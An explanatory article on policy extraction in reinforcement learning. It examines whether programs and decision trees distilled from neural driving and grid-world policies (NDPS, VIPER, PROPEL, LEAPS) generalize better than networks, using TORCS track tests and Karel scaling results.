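# Do decision trees and programs extracted from neural policies generalize better than the networks they came from?

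## What is being compared, and what counts as off-distribution?

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, which computes its actions using many numerical weights that mean little to a human reader. Policy extraction, or distillation, fits a second policy, the student, to imitate the trained network, the teacher. The student is usually a decision tree or a short program. Since 2018, several research groups have reported that these students perform better than networks in conditions absent from training. The strength of this evidence depends on which network each study compared with the student and exactly what changed between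 training and test.

### A car, a network and a program

A racing simulator called TORCS supplies the running example. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to drive a simulated car around one track. At every time step the network receives readings from 29 sensors, among them engine speed (RPM) and the car's position relative to the axis of the track (TrackPos), and it outputs a steering value and an acceleration value. The reward at each step depends on the car's speed, its angle to the track and its distance from the centre line. The return is the total reward that a policy collects in an episode, here one lap. (Many papers shrink later rewards by a constant factor, which keeps the total finite when an episode has no fixed end.)

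Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS) then looks for a program that behaves like the network. One program it found controls acceleration using two of the 29 sensors. If TrackPos is within 0.001 of the centre line, the program aims for an RPM reading of 0.44; otherwise it aims for 0.40. It sets the acceleration by adding 3.97 times the current gap between target and reading, 0.01 times the sum of the recent gaps, and 48.79 times the latest fall in RPM. This is a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller, and it is the entire acceleration policy.

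The program could hardly have looked very different, because the researchers had fixed its general shape in advance. A policy language is the grammar that determines which programs a search can produce, including the sensors and operations they may use. Verma and colleagues added a further restriction, which they call a sketch, that allowed only PID controllers and if-then-else switches between them. A decision-tree policy has a simpler form, a sequence of threshold tests on the observation ("is TrackPos below 0.2?") that ends in an action.

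### Why anyone extracts a policy

One reason to extract a tree or program from a network is to get a policy that people can read. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) give medicine as a field that needs such policies, and they tie readability to how easily a person could retrace the steps from state to action. By that standard, a very deep tree can be harder to read than a compact network.

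Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, extracted decision trees so that they could verify how a policy behaves. A tree divides the space of observations into regions and assigns one action to each. If the physics of the task is also piecewise linear, questions about the policy can be written as linear inequalities and answered with a standard solver. One such question is whether the ball can ever get past the paddle in a toy version of Pong. More recently, *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) extracts trees for the same purpose, fitting one to the policy of each agent in a team.

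People can also edit a program. In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked non-experts to read poorly performing programs and repair them by hand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes tree programs that are extracted from networks and meant to be edited.

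The NDPS paper added better transfer to these aims, meaning better performance off-distribution without further training. Verma and colleagues argued that the policy language favors some policies over others that fit the training track equally well, so a well-designed sketch can guard against overfitting. In their conclusion, they wrote that programs transfer easily "assuming a well-designed sketch". A year later, the introduction to *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) listed better generalization to unseen environments as an advantage of short programs in general, without mentioning the sketch.

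### Extraction step by step

Most extraction methods derive from DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. For the car, it works as follows.

1. The teacher drives, and the experimenter records each observation together with the teacher's action.
2. A supervised learning algorithm fits a student to these pairs.
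3. The student drives, and the experimenter records the observations it meets.
4. The teacher, without driving, supplies the action it would have taken at each of those observations.
5. The new pairs join the old ones, and the learning algorithm fits a fresh student to the whole collection.

The experimenter repeats steps 3 to 5 for a set number of rounds, then keeps the student that does best on a validation test.

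Stopping after step 2 gives behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation. If the student makes a small steering error and drifts towards the verge, its next error is likely to be worse, because the teacher never drifted there and the records contain no example of how to get back. Ross and colleagues showed that if the student disagrees with the teacher on a fraction ε of the states the teacher visits, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the student's total penalty over T steps can exceed the teacher's by as much as T²ε. With a thousand steps and one disagreement in ten thousand states, that is a difference of 100.

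DAgger replaces this bound with one of the form uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error on states that the students themselves reach and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. When the teacher can recover quickly from a mistake, u is small and the excess grows only in proportion to T. If one mistake can end the race, u may be as large as T, and the growth is again quadratic.

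NDPS uses a similar loop. It measures the distance between the program's and the network's outputs on a stored set of sensor histories, searches among programs of similar structure for one that reduces it, and adds histories from the program's own laps. It stops when the program's reward no longer improves, so reward helps determine the final program even though imitation guides the search.

VIPER, the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, deals with the costly slips. After pooling the recorded pairs and before fitting the tree, it draws a new sample from the pool, choosing each state s with probability proportional to

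V*(s) − min_a Q*(s,a).

V*(s) is the return the teacher would collect from state s onwards. Q*(s,a) is the return if the car took action a in s and the teacher drove from then on. V*(s) minus the lowest Q*(s,a) is the return lost by taking the worst available action.

VIPER needs a finite list of actions, so suppose the car can only steer left, steer right or hold straight. On an open straight, these actions might lead to invented returns of 98, 98 and 100, which give a weight of 2, the best return minus the worst. At the entrance to a sharp bend, they might lead to 100, 70 and 20, which give a weight of 80. A recorded moment at the bend is then forty times as likely to enter the new sample as one on the straight. CART, the standard tree-growing algorithm that VIPER uses, counts all errors equally, but the resampled data can contain many copies of the moment at the bend, so an error there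 counts many times. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees small enough to verify, and the weighting helps a small tree use its few tests where a wrong action could lose the most return. The weighting is coarse because it depends on the worst action in a state, even if the tree would choose a less harmful wrong action.

Many networks have no Q-function, because their training adjusts action probabilities directly. In these cases, Bastani and colleagues replace Q-values with the logarithm of the probability that the network gives each action. The weight then measures how unlikely the network makes its least likely action. This is a stand-in for how much reward a wrong action would lose, and it may be a poor one where the network is confidently wrong. Kohler and colleagues do not use this substitute and treat such networks as unsuitable for VIPER's weighting. Their own algorithm is behaviour cloning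 when it runs for one round, DAgger when it runs for several, and VIPER's scheme when the weights are switched on.

All of this happens on the training track, and nothing in the loop directly rewards the student for driving well on other tracks. The loop also queries the teacher in states that the teacher would not have reached by itself. A network that always keeps to the centre line may choose bad actions at the edge of the track, and the student will copy them.

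### Three kinds of shift

"Off-distribution" means outside the range of environments, starting states or sensor readings encountered in training. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes this range in terms of contexts, which are settings that stay fixed within an episode but can vary between episodes, such as a level number, a road surface or a patient. The context can affect where the agent starts, what it observes, how the world responds and what earns reward. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) gives a stricter definition, under which a test is out-of-distribution when the training and test distributions cover different sets of contexts (have different supports).

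A test case can therefore be new without being off-distribution. In Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels, the usual protocol trains an agent on 200 levels and tests it on the full distribution they were drawn from. The agent meets levels it hasn't seen, but they are generated in the same way as its training levels.

The studies in this field change three different things.

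The test environment can differ from the training environment. For example, a car trained on one track is tested on another with different bends and a different width, or an agent trained in one grid world is tested on a larger grid or a new layout of walls.

A test can be off-distribution because the starting state differs from those in training, while the task and the physics stay the same. In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020) train a policy to drive a car out of a gap between two parked cars, then test it on tighter gaps than any in training.

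**Sensors or dynamics.** The car drives on the training track, but some sensors sometimes return a null reading, as in one of the NDPS tests, or the car responds differently because the road surface has changed.

The boundaries between these kinds of change are partly a matter of convention. Kirk and colleagues classify driving in a new location as a change in starting state, whereas Verma and colleagues treat each track as a separate environment. The gap between the parked cars could fit either category. A policy may handle one change and fail at another, so a claim that it "generalizes better" is incomplete unless it specifies the change.

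*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of state from which a test can start: those the agent meets when it follows its own policy, those that only some other policy would reach, and those that no policy could reach in the training environment. For a network that drives cleanly, a car standing sideways on the track is a state of the second kind, because another driver could end up there but the network would not. Testers can produce such states by inserting random actions or by giving the network control halfway through another driver's lap, but they have to alter the simulator to produce unreachable states.

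### Three measures that can disagree

The most direct measure is the off-distribution return, which is the total reward the policy earns on the new track. Another is the training return minus the test return, which Kirk and colleagues call the generalisation gap. The third is the share of training runs that master the test, out of those that mastered the training task. Researchers can measure this because they repeat training with different random seeds, since results vary from seed to seed.

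An invented example shows how much these can differ. A finished lap earns 1, a crash earns 0, and two methods get ten runs each. With method A, all ten cars finish the training track and four finish the new one. With method B, three cars finish the training track, and the same three finish the new one.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Average return on the new track | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Drop from training to test | 0.6 | 0 |
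| Share mastering the test, among runs that mastered training | 4 of 10 | 3 of 3 |

A is the better choice for someone who needs one working car and can train only once, while B is better for someone who can repeat the training and discard the failures. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) found a real disagreement of this kind when they retested the parking task in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*.

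Each measure can mislead. A car that never leaves the starting grid has a drop of zero, so Kirk and colleagues recommend the drop only as a supplement to test performance. Returns from two tracks may not be on the same scale, or the new track may be easier. The share among successful runs leaves out every run that failed in training, which makes a method that seldom learns look better than it is, and it is often calculated from only a few cars.

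### The paired comparison

Suppose a program finishes an unseen track and a network crashes. If the program was extracted from that network, the comparison is paired, and it shows that some difference between teacher and student changed the outcome. Otherwise, the two policies may also differ in random seed, sensors, reward function or training algorithm, any of which could explain the result.

Comparing a program with the network it came from doesn't by itself show why one generalizes better, because the two can differ in more than form. The acceleration program reads two sensors while its teacher reads 29, it learned from states that its own mistakes produced, and NDPS selected it partly for its reward. A useful control is a second network fitted to the same teacher, with the same data and inputs as the program. Kohler and colleagues fit small networks alongside trees and linear rules,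 so this control is practical.

Measuring generalization also requires testing the student and its teacher outside the teacher's training tasks. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) compares each tree with its own teacher, but only on the tasks the teacher trained on, so it does not test transfer. Fidelity, the share of a stated set of inputs on which the student picks the teacher's action, is similarly limited to the inputs used to measure it. The 2026 verification study of agent teams computes it on 20,000 held-out state-action pairs. A student can have high fidelity on inputs from the training environment and still disagree with its teacher completely on a new track. Some disagreement there is necessary for the student to succeed where the teacher fails.

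The main studies differ in what the student learned from, and so in whether a pair exists at all.

| Method | Student | What guides it | Teacher available for a pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDPS | Program | A fixed network, plus reward | Yes |
| VIPER | Decision tree | A fixed network | Yes |
| PROPEL | Program | A network-and-program mixture, retrained each round | Only the mixture from the last round |
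| LEAPS | Program with loops | Reward | No |
| State-machine policies | Program with memory | A trajectory optimizer | No neural teacher |

Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) developed PROPEL because they worried that a program might be unable to express what a fixed network does, so copying the network would lose much of its performance. In each round, PROPEL keeps the current program fixed and trains a network that adds corrections to the program's output. It then uses DAgger-style imitation to turn the corrected policy back into a program. The program's teacher is therefore this corrected policy, which stays close to the program, rather than a network trained separately on the same track.

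LEAPS, from Trivedi and colleagues, has no neural teacher for the task. It first trains neural networks on programs from a randomly generated set of 50,000, until they can translate between programs and points in a continuous space. Given a task, it samples points, runs the corresponding programs, and shifts the sampling towards the points whose programs earned the most reward. Trivedi and colleagues compare these programs with networks that learned the task independently. They also include VIPER trees, which do have a neural teacher.

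The state-machine policies of Inala and colleagues switch between a few modes, such as "forward and left" and "back and right", when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The state machines learn from an optimizer, not from the deep reinforcement learning policies in the same study. The optimizer uses a model of the car's physics to compute a separate sequence of actions for each starting position, and it penalizes sequences that are hard for the state machine to imitate.

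Rajabpour and colleagues' retests are also unpaired, by design. The researchers train new networks, with different inputs or a different reward function, and compare them with the programs. This can show whether a network is able to transfer on these tasks, but not whether a program generalizes differently from the network it was extracted from.

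## Do programs distilled from driving networks cope better with unseen tracks?

In 2018, Verma and colleagues trained a network on each of two TORCS tracks, used NDPS to extract a program from each network, and tested each pair on two other tracks. The programs finished all four new tracks, while the networks crashed on all four. It is unclear how much of this difference comes from the policy being a program, and the answer depends a good deal on how these programs drive.

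### How NDPS builds a driver

The NDPS sketch allows only PID controllers and switches between them. Each controller reads one sensor and responds to the current gap between target and reading (proportional), the sum of the five latest gaps (integral) and the latest change in the reading (derivative). According to *Simulated Car Racing Championship* (Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi, 2013), the manual for a driving competition held in TORCS, the competition software updates the sensors every 20 milliseconds of simulated time. At that rate, a controller uses only the last tenth of a second of readings.

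NDPS searches over templates, which are programs with blanks in place of numbers. It lists templates that fit the sketch, giving priority to short ones, and fills in the blanks by Bayesian optimization. This method tries some values, fits a statistical model of how the outcome depends on them, and uses the model to pick the next values to try. The goal is to minimize the distance between the program's actions and the network's, summed over the stored sensor histories. NDPS then tests the closest matches in the simulator and starts from the one that earns the most reward. In each later round, it removes parts of the current program, replaces them with other code the sketch permits, and tunes the numbers again. If two programs' lap times are within a second of each other, it keeps the one with fewer if-statements.

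Verma and colleagues repeated the search without the network, without the sketch, and without the histories from the program's own laps, removing one at a time and limiting each search to twelve hours. Without the network, the search still found a program for the easier track, CG-Speedway-1, but that program took 127 seconds per lap, compared with 62 for the full method's program. It found no program for the harder track, Aalborg. Without the sketch or without the histories, the search found no program that could finish on either track. So the programs depend on both the network and the researchers' decision to use PID control. They don't report how the program found without the network performs on new tracks, a result that would have helped to separate these two contributions.

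### What the programs do on the road

The acceleration program from Aalborg raises its target for engine speed from 0.40 to 0.44 only when TrackPos, which is 0 on the centre line and 1 or −1 at the edges, is within 0.001 of 0. On a track ten metres wide, the car must be within five millimetres of the centre, so in practice the target is nearly always 0.40. The if-statement seems to matter little. Programs without any if-statements were 0.04 seconds slower per lap on CG-Speedway-1, but about six seconds slower on Aalborg.

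Suppose the engine reading has been steady at 0.30, which is 0.10 below the target of 0.40. The proportional term is 3.97 × 0.10 = 0.397 and the integral term adds 0.005, so the car gets about 40% throttle. If the reading has just risen by 0.01, the derivative term subtracts 0.488 and the throttle closes. The throttle is also closed at a steady 0.40. The program therefore holds the engine just below a fixed ceiling, which limits the car's speed in any one gear, whatever the track looks like. The program from CG-Speedway-1 has a higher ceiling, 0.60.

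The steering program for Aalborg is a single PID controller on TrackPos, with the centre line as its target. If the car stays 0.2 to one side, the program turns the wheel back by about a quarter of its full range (0.97 × 0.2 from the proportional term and 0.05 × 1.0 from the integral term).

The two programs use two sensors in total, and neither gives information about the road ahead. The network gets much more information. *300 lines of python code to demonstrate DDPG with Keras*, a tutorial by yanpanlau (2016), lists TORCS inputs that also add up to 29, including 19 range finders that measure the distance to the track edge, up to 200 metres away. A driver with range finders can slow down before a bend, but the program can only correct its steering once the bend has carried the car off the centre line, which works if the car is going slowly enough.

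### The 2018 track tests

The networks were trained with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous actions such as steering angles. DDPG trains one network to choose actions and a second to estimate the return from those actions, then adjusts the first to raise the estimate. Both networks and programs control only steering and acceleration, with no separate brake. Each policy drove a three-lap race, and the times below are averages per lap. The test tracks listed under each training track are about as difficult as that track.

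| Track | Use | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | Training | 54.3 s | 61.6 s |
| CG track 2 | Test | Crashed after 1,608 m | 100.6 s |
| E-Road | Test | Crashed after 1,902 m | 111.6 s |
| Aalborg | Training | 109.7 s | 158.9 s |
| Alpine 2 | Test | Crashed after 1,688 m | 196.7 s |
| Ruudskogen | Test | Crashed after 3,232 m | 199.8 s |

Each network handled most of the bends it met before failing at one, and a single failure is enough to end a race. At Ruudskogen, where a lap is 3,274 metres, the crash came about 40 metres short of a full lap.

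Verma and colleagues also measured how smoothly the policies steer, using the standard deviation of the steering values over a race on the training track. On CG-Speedway-1 it was 0.60 for the network and 0.13 for the program, and on Aalborg 0.90 and 0.25. Steering normally runs from −1 to 1, so the largest possible standard deviation is 1, for a car that is always at full lock and spends half its time on each side. At 0.90, the Aalborg network must have spent most of the race close to full lock in one direction or the other. It set good lap times this way, but it is a rough driver, and a program that outlasts it on a new track has not beaten a network that drives well. (In a separate test, the programs also kept going much longer when their sensors failed.)

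In the tutorial, yanpanlau trained a network on Aalborg with a reward based on the same three quantities (speed, direction and distance from the centre line), then tested it on a longer track, Alpine 1. It drove for three minutes, then spun and stopped. That network could brake but rarely did, which yanpanlau attributes to braking reducing speed and therefore reward.

The pairing rules out some explanations for the 2018 result, such as a lucky network on one side. Several others remain possible, because the programs used two sensors where the networks used 29, steered more gently, and were slower on the training track, by 13% on CG-Speedway-1 and 45% on Aalborg. The paper doesn't give the number of networks trained, but Rajabpour and colleagues describe its results as covering three models, with the crash distances as averages.

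### PROPEL on five tracks

A year later, Verma and colleagues ran a larger study with PROPEL, which alternates between training a network to correct the program and turning the corrected policy back into a program. They trained policies on five tracks, with 25 seeds per track, and tested the policies from each track on the other four. They trained the comparison networks separately with DDPG, for 600 episodes per track.

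The DDPG networks in this comparison played no part in producing the PROPEL programs. PROPEL started from a simple PID controller that the researchers had written by hand. In the same study, Verma and colleagues did extract NDPS programs and VIPER trees from fixed networks, but they report results for these only on the training tracks.

The table gives the median lap time in seconds for the program, then for the network. "Crash" means that more than half of the 25 seeds failed to complete a lap. The second column gives speeds calculated from the track lengths and the programs' median lap times on their training tracks.

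| Trained on | Program's speed at home | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 122 km/h | – | 124 / crash | crash / crash | crash / crash | crash / crash |
| E-Road | 98 km/h | 102 / 92 | – | crash / crash | crash / crash | crash / crash |
| Aalborg | 63 km/h | 201 / 91 | 228 / crash | – | 217 / crash | crash / crash |
| Ruudskogen | 95 km/h | 131 / crash | 135 / crash | crash / crash | – | crash / crash |
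| Alpine-2 | 53 km/h | 222 / crash | 231 / crash | 184 / crash | crash / crash | – |

Of the 20 pairs of training and test tracks, the programs finished the test track in 10 and the networks in 2. Eight of these pairs are not evidence of how networks transfer, because their training track was Ruudskogen or Alpine-2, which most DDPG networks never learned to drive. After training, 68% of the networks crashed on Ruudskogen and 92% on Alpine-2. In the other 12 pairs, the programs finished 5 and the networks 2.

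Even those 12 pairs are not quite fair to the networks. Of the 25 networks trained on Aalborg, 10 crashed on Aalborg itself. If those 10 also crashed on every other track, only three more crashes on a track would make the table record a failure there. Up to 12 of the 15 networks that had learned Aalborg could then have finished E-Road, and the table would still show a failure. Only 3 of the 25 programs failed on Aalborg, so the same rule affects them much less. The table therefore measures how reliably each method learns as well as how well its policies transfer.

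In the two cases where both the network and the program finished, the network was faster, by 10 seconds in one and 110 in the other. The larger gap was between controllers trained on Aalborg and tested on G-Track, an easier track. The networks sped up, from an average of about 92 km/h on Aalborg to 126 km/h on G-Track. The programs kept roughly the same pace, 63 km/h on Aalborg and 57 km/h on G-Track, as one would expect from a controller with a fixed target for engine speed.

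The programs' results also vary with speed. The slow ones, trained on Aalborg and Alpine-2, finished 6 of their 8 test tracks. The three faster groups finished 4 of 12, and none finished Aalborg or Alpine-2. This is only suggestive, since the slow programs were also trained on harder tracks and may have learned something else there that helped.

More telling, I think most readers would agree, is the hand-written controller that PROPEL started from.

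The starting program finished all five tracks without crashing in 25 runs, at 34 to 38 km/h. PROPEL then trained it for speed on G-Track, which made it more than three times as fast there but caused the resulting programs to crash on three of the other four tracks.

The study also includes regression trees, which are decision trees that output numbers. In the appendix, PROPEL's trees finished 5 of the 20 pairs, compared with 10 for the programs and 2 for the networks. The programs were slower than the trees on every training track, so the slower group again transferred better. But lap speed doesn't explain why the trees transferred better than the networks. The trees lapped E-Road faster than the networks did (79 seconds against 90). On G-Track the two had almost the same median lap time (78 and 79 seconds), yet the trees then finished E-Road in 95 seconds while most of the networks crashed.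 Reliability may explain part of that difference, because 24% of the networks had already crashed on G-Track, against 4% of the trees.

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Verma and colleagues asked whether PROPEL could start from a DDPG network instead of the hand-written controller. The published appendix includes such runs, which crashed on Ruudskogen and Alpine-2 exactly as often as the networks they started from. It gives no results for their programs on unseen tracks, so there is no version of the 2019 transfer table that pairs each program with the network it started from.

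### Retraining the network to drive cautiously

Rajabpour and colleagues proposed that the 2018 programs transferred because they drove slowly, and that a network would transfer too if its reward encouraged it to slow down. They kept DDPG and the 29 sensors and changed one weight in the reward. At each step the network receives

β · V · cos θ − |V · sin θ| − V · |d|,

where V is the car's forward speed, θ is its angle to the track and d is its distance from the centre line. The first term rewards speed along the track, the second penalizes sideways movement, and the third penalizes driving away from the centre. The original reward has β = 1, and the cautious one has β = 0.5.

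Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 slows the car down because it penalises speed when the car drifts far from the centre. When the car is straight and central, going faster still earns more reward. For a car pointing straight along the track, the formula reduces to V · (β − |d|). If d is in the usual TORCS units, with the edge of the track at 1, the original reward increases with speed all the way out to the edge. With β = 0.5, it increases with speed only up to halfway between the centre and the edge, and beyond that point going faster lowers it. Taking a bend too fast pushes the car outwards into this region. Halving β also ranks policies in the same way as leaving it at 1 and doubling both penalties, so the change encourages tidier driving as much as slower driving.

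Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 networks on CG-Speedway-1 (which they call G-Track-1) and 15 on Aalborg. Thirteen of the CG-Speedway-1 networks and four of the Aalborg networks learned to complete laps of the track they trained on, and the researchers ran only those on the test tracks. The program's times are the 2018 figures.

| Track | Program | Cautious networks | Share of networks that finished |
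|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 1:01 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| CG track 2 | 1:40 | 1:48 | 76% of the 13 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | 1:54 | 69% of the 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:16 | 3:13 | 4 of 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | 2:46 | 4 of 4 |

These results show that networks of this kind can transfer between these tracks, which refutes the strong reading of the 2018 tests. The cautious networks received all 29 sensor readings, so the extra inputs alone did not prevent transfer. On Ruudskogen, these networks were 33 seconds a lap faster than the program. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues conclude in *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, the version of the paper published at ICML 2026, that networks can match or exceed the programs, and that what matters is whether training can find a policy that transfers.

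Seventeen of the 30 cautious networks trained on CG-Speedway-1 never learned the track, and neither did 11 of the 15 trained on Aalborg. Counting every training run, about a third of the CG-Speedway-1 networks finished each test track, as did 4 of the 15 Aalborg networks. In the 2019 table, a method fails on a track if more than half of its seeds crash. By that rule, the cautious networks would fail on all six tracks, including the two they trained on. This may not matter to someone who can train many networks and discard the bad ones, but the method is no more reliable than the one it replaces. It looks less reliable on Aalborg, where 27% of its networks learned the track, compared with 60% of the DDPG networks in the 2019 study, although the two sets of training runs may differ in other ways.

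The evidence for the programs is also limited. If the 2018 results cover three models, all three programs transferred. But a method with a true success rate of 69%, the cautious networks' rate on E-Road, would succeed three times in a row about a third of the time, so the data can't show that programs transfer more often than cautious networks that have learned their own track.

The retest also took its results for the original reward from the 2018 paper, and Rajabpour and colleagues did not report a matching set of their own networks with β = 1. If their networks differ from the 2018 ones in architecture or training settings, some of the improvement could come from that. The project page does show a network with the original reward crashing on E-Road and a cautious one finishing, but two videos are weaker evidence than a comparison across 30 seeds.

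Still, the caution hypothesis has support from outside the retest. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that NDPS and PROPEL programs would stop transferring if the search could optimize them better for the training track. PROPEL's history with the hand-written controller comes close to demonstrating this, since it compares programs written in the same policy language.

Caution probably doesn't fully explain the program's transfer to unseen tracks. On CG-Speedway-1, the program was 7 seconds a lap slower than the original network, while the cautious networks were 23 seconds slower. The program also finished both of the matching test tracks, and was faster on them than the cautious networks. So on the easier tracks, the program lost less speed in exchange for transfer than the networks did. On Aalborg and its test tracks, the networks had the advantage. Lap times are a crude guide here, because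 whether a car crashes depends on how fast it enters a particular bend, which none of these studies reports.

A more direct test would be easy to run. The program's speed depends on one number, its target for engine speed, so a researcher could raise the target from 0.40 in small steps and record the lap time at which the program starts to crash on Ruudskogen. The researcher could then run the same test on the original network, capping its engine speed at the same values. If the two crashed at similar speeds, the program's form would explain little of the difference in how they cope with unseen tracks.

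## Do programs scale to larger or tighter versions of a task where networks fail?

None of the programs in the best-known studies of scaling were extracted from a neural network. These studies can show whether programs handle larger mazes or tighter parking spaces better than networks do, but not how extraction affects scaling.

### From a 12×12 grid to a 100×100 grid

Karel, a robot on a grid of cells, can move forward, turn left or right, and pick up or put down a marker. Trivedi and colleagues used a policy language with those five actions, if-statements, loops, and tests for whether the cell ahead, to the left or to the right is clear and whether the robot's own cell holds a marker. Nothing in the language refers to coordinates, grid size or anything more than one cell away.

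The tests used five tasks, each at two grid sizes. In StairClimber, the robot climbs a staircase to a marker, and in Maze, it finds a marker in a random maze. In FourCorner, it places a marker in each corner of the grid. In TopOff, it walks along the bottom row and adds a marker wherever there already is one. Harvester starts with a marker in every cell, and the robot must collect them all. The training grids were 8×8 for Maze and Harvester and 12×12 for the other three tasks. The maximum score on each task is 1.

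LEAPS searches a continuous space with 256 dimensions. It is trained to place programs with similar behaviour close together, so a small step from a fairly good program may reach a slightly better one. In each of up to 1,000 rounds, LEAPS tries up to 64 points around a centre, then moves the centre to a weighted average of the best few.

Trivedi and colleagues then ran the resulting programs, unchanged, on 100×100 grids. In the table, the first number is the average score at the training size and the second is the score at 100×100.

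| Task | LEAPS program | Recurrent network, local view | Fully convolutional network, whole grid | VIPER tree, local view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.13 / 0.00 | 1.00 / −0.20 | 0.02 / 0.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.04 | 0.97 / 0.01 | 0.69 / 0.10 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.36 / 0.37 | 0.20 / 0.00 | 0.40 / 0.40 |
| TopOff | 0.81 / 0.21 | 0.63 / 0.15 | 0.28 / 0.01 | 0.30 / 0.03 |
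| Harvester | 0.45 / 0.00 | 0.32 / 0.02 | 0.46 / 0.02 | 0.51 / 0.04 |

The recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, receives the same yes-or-no test results as the programs. The fully convolutional network reads every cell and accepts a grid of any size. On StairClimber and Maze, the programs' scores did not drop at the larger size, while every alternative scored 0.10 or less.

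Trivedi and colleagues also tested an ordinary convolutional network, which scored 0.01 or less on all five tasks at 100×100. The network's input layer fits only one grid size, so they trained a new network from scratch on the large grid. The low scores therefore reflect a failure to learn on that grid, not a failure to transfer from a smaller one.

The VIPER trees have neural teachers, but these appear to have been the ordinary convolutional networks, which can't run on a larger grid, so the trees can't be compared with their teachers at 100×100. The trees did poorly on StairClimber even at the training size. Such a tree takes the same action whenever its tests have the same results, but climbing stairs requires different actions in cells that look alike.

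### Programs that do not scale

The programs LEAPS produced for TopOff and Harvester did not scale. The TopOff program finds a marker and adds another, then repeats this twice more, because a training row contains three markers on average. Longer rows contain more markers, and the program's score on them fell from 0.81 to 0.21. The Harvester program is a list of moves and pick-ups with no loop, so on a large grid it stops after collecting a tiny fraction of the markers.

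An even clearer case is a FourCorner program from the experiment in which non-experts repaired programs by hand. It makes the robot take nine steps, put down a marker and turn right, four times. It scores 1.0 on the 12×12 grid, where the corners are nine steps apart. On a 100×100 grid it would score 0, because a marker in the wrong place forfeits the whole reward. Changing "nine steps" to "until the way ahead is blocked" would make it work at any size. The policy language allows both versions, and both earn the same reward on the training grid.

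LEAPS also missed good programs that the language could express. Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, replaced its search with hill climbing. Their method starts from a random program, makes 250 variants by rewriting random parts, and moves to a better variant or restarts if there is none. It scored 1.00 on all five tasks at the training sizes, including Harvester, in 32 independent runs. A better search over LEAPS's own space of points also scored 1.00 on all five, so the low Harvester score came from the way LEAPS searched. But a program that counts nine steps could also score 1.00 at the training sizes, so these scores don't show that the programs scale to larger ones.

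### A network with the program's view

Rajabpour and colleagues retested Karel with a much simpler network that has no memory and a single small hidden layer. Its inputs are the same local tests the programs use, plus the robot's last action. They trained 30 of these networks per task on the small grids. On StairClimber, Maze, FourCorner and TopOff, the networks averaged 1.00 at both the training size and 100×100, with no variation between seeds. On Harvester, they averaged 0.59 at the training size and 0.04 at 100×100.

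This refutes the claim that networks can't generalize to a larger grid on these tasks. On FourCorner and TopOff, the networks also did far better than the LEAPS programs at both grid sizes.

Maze shows why a program that checks only nearby cells can work on larger versions of a task. In an example solution that Trivedi and colleagues wrote by hand, the robot repeats the same steps until it reaches the marker. If the cell on its right is clear, it turns right; otherwise, it turns left until the cell ahead is clear. It then moves. In effect, the robot follows the right-hand wall. If all the walls of the maze are connected, this takes it through every corridor, and a larger maze only takes longer.

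A network without memory can follow this rule only if it gets its last action as input. Suppose the robot walks north, finds the cell to its right clear and turns to face east. The cell on its right is now the one it just came from, which is also clear. A network given only the local tests would turn right again and keep spinning. The program avoids this because its next instruction is to move, and a network that also gets its last action can learn to move after every right turn.

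Four independent yes-or-no readings and five possible last actions make 80 possible inputs on a grid of any size, plus those at the first step, before any action. A 100×100 maze may be outside the training distribution, but nearly all the inputs the network receives there will already have appeared in training. By contrast, the input to a network that reads the whole grid grows from 1,024 numbers on an 8×8 grid to 160,000 on a 100×100 grid.

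Yet the local view can't be the whole explanation, because the recurrent network of 2021 also had it and still fell from 1.00 on small mazes to 0.04 on large ones. Rajabpour and colleagues removed the memory, added the last action, changed the training starts and ran their own search for good settings, so their result doesn't show which of these changes mattered most. The values they list for that search allow 216 combinations. They report that four combinations besides the chosen one also transferred fully on most of the tasks, but they don't report how many failed to.

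Even a perfect policy would score only about 0.52 on the large Harvester grid, because Rajabpour and colleagues stopped each test after 10,000 steps. The grid has 98 × 98 = 9,604 cells inside its outer wall, and the robot needs one action to pick up each marker and another to reach the next.

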